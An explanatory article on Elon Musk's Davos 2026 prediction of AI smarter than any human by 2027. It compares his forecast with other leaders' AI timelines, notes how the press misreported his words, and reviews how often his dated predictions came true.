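# Elon Musk's Davos 2026 forecast of AI smarter than any human

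## What Musk predicted at Davos in January 2026

On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk said that artificial intelligence (AI) might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be no later than 2027. He was speaking in Davos, Switzerland, at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based nonprofit. The meeting draws heads of government, billionaires and the world's press. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called an AI timeline, and Musk had a commercial stake in his. At the time he ran Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot named Optimus; SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites; and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

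Musk had never appeared at Davos before and had mocked it for years. In 2022 he asked on X, his social network, whether the organisers were "trying to be the boss of Earth" (Bloomberg, *Musk, Davos’ Most High-Profile Hater, to Make First Appearance*, 2026). That December he said he had declined an invitation because it sounded "boring af" (Brezar, *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance*, 2026). A Forum spokesman said in 2023 that Musk had not been invited since 2015, which contradicts Musk's account. Relations improved in 2025, when the organisers invited both Musk and the newly elected Donald Trump. Musk stayed away that year and joined the 2026 programme only at the last minute. Twenty minutes before the session, he was asking his followers on X what he should say (Reuters, *Elon Musk makes surprise Davos appearance in striking reversal*).

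Musk's host was Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock and interim co-chair of the Forum. Semafor, in *How Larry Fink (and Donald Trump) saved Davos* (2026), credited Fink with reviving the event after its longtime chair, Klaus Schwab, left. Fink opened by praising Tesla's returns to shareholders and closed by calling Musk "a great friend". The session lasted 30 minutes and skipped Greenland and Ukraine, according to RTÉ's *In Davos debut, Musk says US tariffs make solar power a challenge*. AFP, in *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all*, noted that Fink did not press Musk on the sexualised deepfakes that people had made with Grok. Fink also did not ask what "smarter than any human" meant. Right after the AI forecast, he said that time was short and he wanted to "humanize" Musk.

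### Three claims with three levels of confidence

The World Economic Forum published a transcript of the conversation. It contains obvious errors, but a second, time-stamped transcript, Rev's *Musk Speaks at WEF* (2026), matches it on the AI forecast except for a false start. About 27 minutes in, Fink asked Musk to look 10 or 20 years ahead, and asked whether he was more certain about the next three years than about the next five or ten. Musk first said, "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years", and then made three claims in three sentences.

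For 2026, Musk said only that "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of the year. Taken strictly, this claim is almost impossible to refute, because something can be possible and still not happen. "Might" suggests he saw more than a remote chance, since few people would use the word on a stage for a one-in-a-thousand chance, but he gave no probability.

For 2027 he went further, saying, "I would say no later than next year." The words "I would say" mark this as his opinion, but the deadline is still 31 December 2027. This is his firm prediction about a single AI and a single human, and it is the one that events can plainly prove wrong, provided people agree on what would count.

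Musk's last claim was that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively", "probably by 2030 or 2031". "Probably" implies better than even odds. The date is imprecise. He described it as five years away, which means January 2031, but "by 2031" could mean as late as the end of that year. The claim also helps explain his disclaimer about ten years, since someone who expects AI to surpass all of humanity in five years has a reason not to guess what comes after.

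### What "smarter" could mean

Musk did not define "smarter", and he did not use either of the field's two standard terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, while superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. His forecast can therefore be read in two ways, which would require very different tests.

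On the narrow reading, AI is smarter than any human once it does better than the best specialists in some demanding fields, such as mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, had gone unproved since 1859. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that they released it as roughly 17 million lines of code and that two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed it the next day. The proof is not a clean comparison between AI and "any human", however. The headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) gives AI all the credit, but by Alpöge's own account he guided the search and Claude made a crucial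 suggestion late in the argument.

The broad reading is much harder to satisfy, because AI must be at least as good as the best person at every task done with the mind or a computer. The system that helped prove the theorem, or some other single system, would also have to match the best trial lawyer at preparing a case, the best novelist at writing a novel and the best chief executive at planning a company's next five years. It would fail the test if it had even one lasting weakness. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a similar bar for what it calls "full" AGI, which must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level. It adds that no human has this kind of intelligence, which is closer to that of a large group of top experts combined. The same chapter says that AI can be far above human level in some abilities and well below it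 in others, which is the main difficulty here.

Musk's wording gives hints in both directions but does not settle which reading he meant. People who call someone smarter than anyone else usually mean smarter overall, which favours the broad reading. But he left about four years between AI beating any one human and AI beating all of humanity, which is a hint against it. If beating any one human already requires the combined skill of many top experts, AI would cover much of the distance to beating all of humanity before those four years start.

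Others were having the same argument that month. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which falls between the narrow and broad readings. The writer Dean Ball had suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, basically met this standard. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and argued that people should set out clearer milestones in any case. They disagreed even though they had a written definition to apply, which Musk did not offer.

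### More robots than people

Earlier in the conversation, Musk began his robot forecast with a formula. He said that with a large number of humanoid robots, economic output is the "average productivity per robot times the number of robots". This is true by definition, so it does not show that either number will grow.

In what Musk called the benign scenario, there would be so many robots that they would "saturate all human needs" and people could not think of anything more to ask of them. (The Forum's transcript omits the word "needs".) The Forum's transcript also has "we" building the robots, where Rev's has "the robots" building them. The difference matters because robots that build robots could multiply far faster than factories with human staff could make them. Musk expected billions of humanoids, at least one for everyone on Earth, to mind children, look after pets and care for elderly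 parents. When Fink asked what would become of human purpose, Musk answered that "nothing's perfect" and that a world cannot have both work that people must do and abundance for all.

Musk did not say at Davos what year robots would outnumber people, though he had given one before. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he put it at 2040, according to Fortune (2024). Saba and Makary (2024), in *Elon Musk*, reported for Reuters that he predicted at least 10 billion humanoid robots by then, at $20,000 to $25,000 each.

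The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. To meet the forecast, factories would have to build that many robots in 20 years, or 410 million a year. The world made 96.4 million motor vehicles in 2025, according to *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, a release from OICA, the international association of vehicle makers. The robot industry would have to start at once at more than four times that output and hold the pace for two decades. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a humanoid is a much smaller machine than a car. But it also leaves out population growth and the need to replace worn-out robots. The Census Bureau expects 9 billion people by 2039, which raises the figure to at least 450 million robots a year. If each robot lasted ten years, keeping 8.2 billion in service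 would take 820 million new ones a year.

Actual production is far lower. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted just over 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. That is about one robot for every 8,000 that the 20-year schedule needs. More than 60% of the robots shipped in that half-year went into entertainment, performance, research and producing training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, so few were doing the kind of work that Musk's formula multiplies.

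A young industry does not grow in a straight line, though. IDC, in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), forecast more than 510,000 robot shipments by 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year. If that rate continued, which IDC does not predict, yearly output would reach about 400 million in 2040, and the total ever built would overtake the human population around 2044. Factories would have to make nearly 6 billion robots in that year alone, some 60 times the number of vehicles made in 2025. Without a date, Musk's prediction requires only that growth continue for long enough, but the 2040 date he gave in Riyadh would require even faster growth.

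### The other dates, and electricity

Musk attached dates to several other things during the half hour, with varying firmness.

| Forecast | Date | His wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimus robots doing more complex factory tasks | End of 2026 | "I think" |
| Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027 | "probably", "I think" |
| Tesla robotaxis very widespread in the US | End of 2026 | "will be" |
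| European approval for Tesla's supervised self-driving, with China on a similar timing | February 2026 | "hopefully" |
| Full reusability of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket | 2026 | "hopefully" |
| Capacity at Tesla and SpaceX to make 100 gigawatts of solar power a year in the US | About three years | "probably" |
| Space as the cheapest place to put AI computing | Two years, three at the latest | "will be true" |

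Musk made his robotaxi and space-computing forecasts as confidently as he set the 2027 deadline for AI. He supported the space forecast by arguing that a solar panel in orbit yields about five times as much energy as one on the ground, because night, weather, seasons and the atmosphere don't reduce its output, and that a radiator facing away from the sun can shed the heat. He added that a fully reusable Starship would cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100. He was more guarded about Optimus. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* that two days earlier Musk had warned that production would be "agonizingly slow" at first.

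Musk closed by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. This was advice about how to live, and he did not withdraw any of his predicted dates, though AFP treated the remark as a caveat to the forecasts.

Musk named only one obstacle, saying "The limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power." He said chip production was rising exponentially while electricity supply grew by a few percent a year. (The Forum's transcript attributes the percentages to Musk and garbles them. In Rev's transcript, Fink says "3%, 4% a year max" and Musk agrees.) Musk predicted that very soon, perhaps in 2026, the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on. He made an exception for China, which he said was installing over 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. He equated that to about 250 gigawatts of steady power after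 allowing for night and cloud, or half of average US consumption.

Musk was talking about deployment, or how many people and firms can use AI at once. An electricity shortage would do more to slow the spread of a very capable system than to stop one company from building the first. The shortage therefore matters less for his 2027 deadline than for the billions of robots, which would all need charging.

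### How reports changed his words

Many people learned of the forecast through news reports, several of which altered it. The most common change was to drop the "might". AFP reported that Musk predicted models "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and Brezar's report for Euronews was similar. The headline of NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) changed "might" to "will". The article itself kept "might" but merged the next two sentences, so that "no later than next year" runs directly into "probably by 2030 or 2031" and the firm deadline is lost. Business Today's *AI smarter than any human is coming by next year* (2026) put "Definitely by next year" in quotation marks, though neither transcript contains that phrase.

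*Live from Davos 2026*, the World Economic Forum's live blog (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), shortened Musk's "probably by 2030 or 2031" to "By 2030". *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, the Forum's later summary (Akram, 2026), kept his "might".

Musk said that Optimus was already doing simple factory tasks and would do more complex ones by the end of 2026. Brezar also misreported these dates, writing that the robot would do simple tasks by the end of the year and complex ones within 12 months. CBS News' *Elon Musk, a fierce Davos critic, tells World Economic Forum* (2026) reported them correctly.

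Two reports misstated when Musk expected AI to surpass any individual human, so a reader would judge his forecast by the wrong date. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) reported him as saying that AI was "already" smarter than any individual human, which turned his prediction into a claim about the present. It also said he expected robots to outnumber people "soon", a word he did not use. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk warns AI could surpass human intelligence by 2031* (2026) gave 2031 as the latest date for AI to surpass a single human, four years after the limit Musk had set.

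## How the forecast compared with other AI timelines in early 2026

In January 2026, Musk's 2027 deadline was among the earliest predictions by prominent people in AI, though the head of one rival company expected much the same. Others expected comparable AI around 2030 or some years later, and a few thought it was remote or that the question was a poor one. They did not all have the same ability in mind, so their dates mean little without knowing what each person was predicting.

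### The case for 2026 or 2027

Musk gave little argument for his dates at Davos. He had made his fullest case on 8 April 2024, in an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He said the computers dedicated to AI were increasing "at least by a factor of 10 every year", and perhaps by that much every six to nine months. DailyAI reported that he also cited almost daily software breakthroughs and concluded that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. According to a Financial Times account carried by The Irish Times (2024), the forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up.

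This argument is strong as a claim about inputs, because gains in hardware and software multiply each other. If a company has ten times the computing power, and better software needs half as much of it for the same result, the effect is a twentyfold increase in what forecasters call effective compute. Hardware alone increases a thousandfold in three years if it grows tenfold a year. Tenfold growth every six months would produce a millionfold increase over the same period.

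Turning a growth rate into a date requires knowing how much effective compute is needed. At tenfold annual growth, an AI smarter than any human would arrive in one year if it takes ten times the effective compute of today's best model, and in six years if it takes a million times as much. Musk gave no such figure, and nobody had a reliable one. Some abilities may also not come from more compute of the present kind, in which case no multiple would be enough.

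Growth in compute is also different from growth in ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model used by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. In this model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to an index of AI capabilities. If that assumption is right, tenfold growth in compute every year would raise the index by the same amount each year, which is much less dramatic than the hardware figures suggest. Musk's figure also covered all AI computers, and no company trains one model on all of them. In the same interview, he said that xAI was using 20,000 Nvidia chips to train Grok 2 and would need 100,000 for Grok 3, a fivefold increase.

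Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at Davos the same week as Musk, in a session called "The Day After AGI". The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him of his earlier prediction that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do anything people can and match Nobel prizewinners in many subjects. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he didn't think this would turn out to be "that far off". Later in the session he said AI might be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that", which would be January 2027 to January 2028, or slightly later.

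He reasoned that AI companies would build models good at coding and AI research and use them to produce the next generation faster. That generation would be better at the same work, and so on. He said some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He guessed that models were six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. He also named things that AI could not easily speed up, including chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. He thought the process could take a few years, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

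The engineers' experience supports the claim that models can write the code, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the whole cycle can run. If coding took half the time needed to develop a new model, even instant coding would only double the speed of development unless the other half also got faster. Amodei accepted that the speed of the cycle was the uncertain part, and said that he might be wrong and people with longer timelines might be right.

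Some outsiders thought Amodei's forecast was far too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%, using its own more precise definition. The essay gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for intermediate predictions that people could check. Amodei also had a financial interest, since Anthropic was raising money at the time. But he told the Davos audience that he would prefer a slower timeline because it would give society longer to prepare.

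### The case for around 2030 or later

He was referring to the slower timeline of Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was sitting beside him. A year earlier Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans by the end of the decade. At Davos he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later he described his timelines as "five to 10 years", which means 2031 to 2036 if counted from January 2026. The two statements are not quite consistent, because a 50% chance by 2030 puts half the probability before that range begins. The 50% figure is more exact and probably the better guide to his view.

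Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics were moving fast, which he attributed to how easy it is to check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. Testing a prediction about a chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment, which takes time however clever the system is. He also thought that solving an existing problem was much easier than coming up with a new question or hypothesis, which he called the highest level of scientific creativity. He said "one or two missing ingredients" might still stand in the way, and mentioned world models (a system's internal model of how its surroundings behave) and continual learning (the ability to go on learning after training). His definition of AGI also includes working robots, which makes it harder to meet than one limited to work on a computer.

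Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a similar date with less detail. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, a Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), reported his view and noted that rival AI billionaires expected AI to reach that point even sooner.

The most exact forecasts that month came from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of how very capable AI might arrive. On 27 January 2026, five days after Musk spoke, the group set out its members' views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had a median of December 2030 for AGI, meaning he thought it as likely to arrive before that date as after. Eli Lifland's median was January 2035. Both defined AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the broad reading of Musk's words.

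According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median was 2027, the year of Musk's deadline, from December 2022 until January 2025. He then moved it later in stages, partly because progress was somewhat slower than in the group's scenario. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by November 2025. That last shift, four years in seven months, is larger than the gap between Musk's deadline and Hassabis's 50% date.

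The group complained that several newspapers had treated 2027 as a confident prediction. Some had also compared its old most likely year with a new figure based on median estimates. The most likely year can fall well before the median, the date by which AGI is 50% likely, if a forecaster thinks AGI could well come soon but might also take decades. A median of December 2030 means that AGI by the end of 2027 is less likely than not, but it does not rule it out.

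### Far off, or the wrong question

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In January 2026 he dismissed what he called "God AI" on the No Priors podcast. Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry* quoted him describing it as a system that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well". He saw no researchers with any reasonable ability to build one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, he allowed that it might exist someday, but on a "biblical" or "galactic" scale of time.

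Huang set a higher bar than Musk did, so his remark does not contradict Musk's forecast as directly as it seems to. No human reads a genome supremely well, so an AI could beat every person at everything people do and still fall short of Huang's description. Huang also made the remark while arguing that talk of doom was hurting the industry. Nvidia benefits if people believe that AI is useful and not dangerous, much as Musk benefits if they believe that it is about to become extraordinary.

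Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, objected on more technical grounds. He had argued for years that making language models larger would not produce human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly by predicting text and lack a sound grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. If he is right, Musk's hardware argument fails because the extra compute goes into the wrong kind of system. The objection overlaps with Hassabis's view that some ingredients were missing, but Hassabis thought researchers would probably supply them within a decade or so. It also has less force against a system that combines a language model with other parts, and Musk's forecast was about AI of any kind.

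Others doubted that a single threshold was worth arguing over. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, called AI "jagged" in the Forum's recording, meaning superhuman in some areas and very limited in others. He did not expect AGI to arrive suddenly. The working definition used by the Forum's council on AGI required only human-like cognitive performance across a range of digital settings. Larsen said some systems already met it to some extent, which would make the 2027 deadline too cautious by that standard.

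### How much of the disagreement is about dates

The table shows the positions as they stood in January 2026.

| Who | What the person predicted | Date | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | Possibly by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 | None |
| Amodei | AI better than humans at everything | One to two years, maybe a little longer | None |
| Altman | AI that surpasses human intelligence | By 2030 | None |
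| Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | End of the decade | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 | 50% |
| Lifland | Same as Kokotajlo | January 2035 | 50% |
| Huang | "God AI", supremely good at languages, genomes, proteins and physics | Someday, far off | None |

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree only about dates, since they use the same definition and the same model but are four years apart. Amodei and Hassabis also disagree mostly about dates, since both set a very high bar. Amodei thought their difference came down to how fast AI could take over coding and so speed up its own development, and Hassabis agreed that this was the thing to watch. Huang most clearly uses a different threshold, and his remark is compatible with almost any date for the others.

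Musk's forecast is hard to compare with the others because he did not define his terms. If he meant that AI would match or beat the best people at nearly everything, his deadline is three years earlier than Kokotajlo's median and seven years earlier than Lifland's. If he meant something narrower, such as AI outdoing every mathematician, he might not disagree with either of them. Lifland could expect that in 2027 and still think the broader milestone would take until 2035.

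The table is not a fair sample of expert opinion. Four of the seven people in it run companies that build AI, one sells chips to those companies, and two forecast AI for a living. Lifland wrote that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because people drawn to AI and AI safety tend to favour them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also gave only limited weight to the AI company researchers who expected AI to automate AI research soon, because many other researchers had longer timelines.

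### Who has moved since January

Kokotajlo and Lifland were the first to revise their forecasts, and they moved closer to Musk's. In April 2026 they brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033 respectively. The main reason was faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his bar for full coding automation from reliably doing three-year tasks to reliably doing one-year tasks.

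By August the group had grown less happy with using time horizons to forecast dates. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to an "automated coder", meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They were not sure that any finite time horizon would. Musk's hardware argument has the same problem, though it relies on a different quantity.

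Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one, the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed, that the added speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The added speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the method gives a date of about May 2028.

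Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 delays the date by only about five months, so the threshold matters less here than in Musk's argument. The starting point has a larger effect. Using Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift, 1.04 times, pushes the date to about spring 2030. Two other methods gave Kokotajlo similar answers, which made him somewhat more confident. However, the group admitted that its members' existing beliefs might have subconsciously biased their estimates. An automated coder is also only a stage on the way to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Overall, the group's timelines became slightly shorter in August.

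Altman's descriptions of AI progress have changed much more than his predicted dates. In February 2026 he said that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). In July he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The term usually means a point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast to foresee. Yet on 30 November he still described superintelligence as something to "look ahead to", and he called for limits on how smart it could become relative to people.

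Altman also grew impatient with the argument over definitions. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an interview from September, he accepted a definition of AGI much like OpenAI's own, but thought that focusing too much on whether AI had met it could distract people from the size of the change. This is a fair point about policy, but judging a forecast requires a clear threshold.

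Huang called "God AI" remote and later said "I think we've achieved AGI" on the Lex Fridman podcast. Field (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, noted that he then seemed to walk the AGI claim back slightly. His statements about "God AI" and AGI do not conflict, because he was talking about two different things. Treating the terms as synonyms would make him seem to have moved the furthest, shortening his timeline by centuries.

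Amodei has become more worried that the process he described at Davos is close. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that on 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, because models might soon be able to build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In January Amodei had said that companies could not simply slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. Delays like these mean that AI could reach a threshold later than is technically possible, a distinction most of the January forecasts did not make. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast only when AI could reach a threshold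 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas Musk's deadline is for when AI will reach one.

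## Musk's record of missed predictions and how much it counts

Musk gave no probability for his 2027 deadline, and hardware growth alone does not imply a date, so anyone who accepts the deadline is relying partly on his judgement. He rates that judgement highly, complaining in *Elon Musk’s vision of the future* (2026), an article based on an interview with The Economist, that people "don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass". He has made dozens of predictions whose dates have passed, including several about AI, and most did not come true on time.

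### His earlier dates for AI

In July 2020 Musk told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In May 2022 he posted that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported that Musk had brought his forecast forward in his April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen. He repeated the new date on X that December.

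| When Musk spoke | AI smarter than any one human | AI ahead of all humans together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | By July 2025 ("vastly smarter") | No date |
| April 2024 | Probably around the end of 2025 | Probably in five years, or April 2029 |
| December 2024 | Increasingly likely by the end of 2025 | Maybe by 2027 or 2028, and about 100% likely by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Possibly by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 | Probably by 2030 or 2031 |

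Musk's Davos forecast implies that his predictions for 2025 were wrong. He said AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, which he probably wouldn't have said if he thought it already was.

Musk's date for AI overtaking all of humanity seems to be slipping as fast as time passes. He said "five years" in both April 2024 and January 2026, so the date moved from April 2029 to January 2031, a slip of 21 months in 21 months. The December 2024 post is an exception, because in it he brought the date forward by about a year and treated 2030 as a near certainty. Thirteen months later, he said "probably by 2030 or 2031".

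The two "five years" claims were also not quite the same. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the April 2024 statement in full, and the statement's second half is about the total "sentient compute" of AI exceeding that of all humans. The world could have that much computing without having an AI that reasons better than humanity does.

The date for overtaking one human followed a different pattern. Apart from Musk's looser remark about AGI in 2022, it moved by only about five months between July 2020 and December 2024, and then by one to two years at Davos. This looks more like an ordinary forecast that Musk replaced after it failed than a date that always stays the same distance away.

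### How often his dated predictions came true

Four statements about AI are too few to judge a forecaster by. In April 2025, Greenberg and Travis M. published a much larger count in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* on Clearer Thinking, a website that offers tools for better reasoning. They searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", searched Google for interviews and news stories, and asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to find as many of his predictions as it could. They checked each result by hand. They kept only predictions whose deadline, stated or implied, had passed. They left out trivial predictions and anything Musk could easily make happen himself, such as a Tesla announcement on a given day.

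Of the remaining 43 predictions, 7 (16%) came true on time. Seventeen of the 43 were about Tesla and cars and 10 were about SpaceX, with 2 hits in each group. Only one was about AI, and it was a miss. It cannot have been one of the forecasts in the table above, because none of their dates had passed by April 2025.

Some of the scoring took judgement. In 2012, Musk said that China's property crisis would "explode" and that "they can't hide it for much longer". A severe slump did begin in 2021, so whether he was right depends on how many years "much longer" allows. The authors published their spreadsheet so that readers could disagree with individual scores.

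Calibration is how well a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. In 2024 Musk posted that he generally aims for the 50th-percentile date, so that half his predictions will be late and half early. A 16% hit rate would match a stated confidence of 16%, but Musk's aim implies 50%. If each of the 43 predictions had an independent 50% chance of coming true on time, the probability of 7 or fewer hits would be about 4.5 in a million.

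That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it counts predictions that were not independent as separate misses. Musk made versions of the same claim about self-driving for years. In 2014 he was confident that in less than a year a Tesla would go from highway on-ramp to exit without the driver touching the controls. According to Quartz, he promised in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be running "next year for sure". In 2020 he told investors he was "very confident" that the company's Full Self-Driving software would be finished that year. All of these predictions depended on the belief that the remaining problems were nearly solved, so they failed together when that belief was wrong.

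Musk was overconfident under any reasonable analysis of his predictions. Excluding those about Tesla or cars leaves 5 hits in 26, and a fair coin flipped 26 times would do that badly or worse about once in 800 tries. Even if all 43 predictions were so closely related that they counted as only 12 independent ones, with 2 hits, the chance would be about 1 in 50.

Musk's defenders can say that he aims at hard targets. Greenberg and Travis M. compare this to archery, where hitting 16% of shots would be superb for someone on a galloping horse shooting at distant drones but terrible for someone standing ten feet from a large target. His hit rate alone is therefore not enough to call him a bad forecaster. But the difficulty of his projects does not excuse his poor calibration, because he chooses the dates. A harder project calls for a later date, and someone who really picks the 50th-percentile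 date should be on time about half the time, however hard the projects are.

Missed dates may also be easier to find than met ones, since journalists have more reason to write about a failure. Greenberg and Travis M. acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They published a preliminary version to collect predictions they had overlooked, and thousands of people saw it, but the corrections made no meaningful difference. For the hit rate to reach 50%, they would have to have overlooked 29 successful predictions and no failed ones.

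Musk has sometimes been "spot-on", according to Chirinos's *Elon Musk’s wildest predictions about the future* (2022). More recently, he met his deadline for starting production of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Startup Daily's *A billionaire who spent 10 years predicting things* (2025) recounts that in October 2024 he said production would start in 2026, then changed this to "before 2027", joking that "I tend to be a little optimistic with timeframes". Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Cybercabs were in service in Austin and Dallas by 2 December 2026.

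A strict count also treats a prediction that came true a year late the same as one that never came true. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* separates the two. MuskOmeter is a satirical website, so its figures deserve less trust than the Clearer Thinking study, but it publishes its scoring rules. Of 73 predictions it no longer lists as pending, 8 came true on time, 14 came true late, 5 came partly true and 46 failed. Most of what Musk got right came late, taking on average about twice as long as he promised. Doubling the 23 months between Davos and the end of 2027 would give about December 2029, close to some of the other forecasters' medians. This estimate is generous, because the average leaves out predictions that have still not come true.

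### What his critics conclude

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for AI, argues that Musk usually repeats an old prediction and quietly gives it a later date. He was responding to an August 2026 post in which Musk again gave the end of 2027, this time for AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus saw this as the April 2024 forecast with 2025 changed to 2027.

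Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed theirs several times, in both directions, but they published a definition, a model and an explanation of each change, so others could see what had gone wrong. Musk offered no such account at Davos. In his favor, the August date was the same as his January deadline, so he had not moved it in seven months.

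Marcus twice offered to bet Musk $1 million, once on the April 2024 forecast and once on the August 2026 one, and says he got no response either time. Another chief executive offered $10 million on the first, according to an earlier Quartz article. Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes, since $1 million is trivial to him and he had no need to give a critic publicity. A bet would have been useful mainly because the two men would have had to agree on a written definition of "smarter". Marcus pointed out that computers have, in some sense, been "smarter" than people for decades.

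The critics also see a commercial motive. Marcus says Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Quartz argued that Musk went to Davos to win over the regulators, financiers and infrastructure people whose help he needs. It described a date such as the end of next year as "close enough to model" and "far enough away to forgive".

The motive is real, and it would explain why Musk's dates are so much more often too early than too late. But so would ordinary optimism about his own projects, or setting tight deadlines to make staff work faster. The record doesn't show which explanation is right. Greenberg and Travis M. set the question aside and took Musk at his word, because he had told people how to read his dates. If he instead meant them as marketing or motivation, the Davos deadline is even weaker as a forecast.

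Marcus also blames the press for usually repeating Musk's predictions without asking how earlier ones turned out. He names Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist as one of the few journalists who challenged Musk. At Davos, Fink did not ask about the 2025 forecast, which had expired three weeks earlier.

### The other Davos dates in early December 2026

Musk made several shorter-range predictions in the same half hour, and these are a more current test of his forecasting than a list of predictions going back to 2012. Most have deadlines at the end of December, so they are still open.

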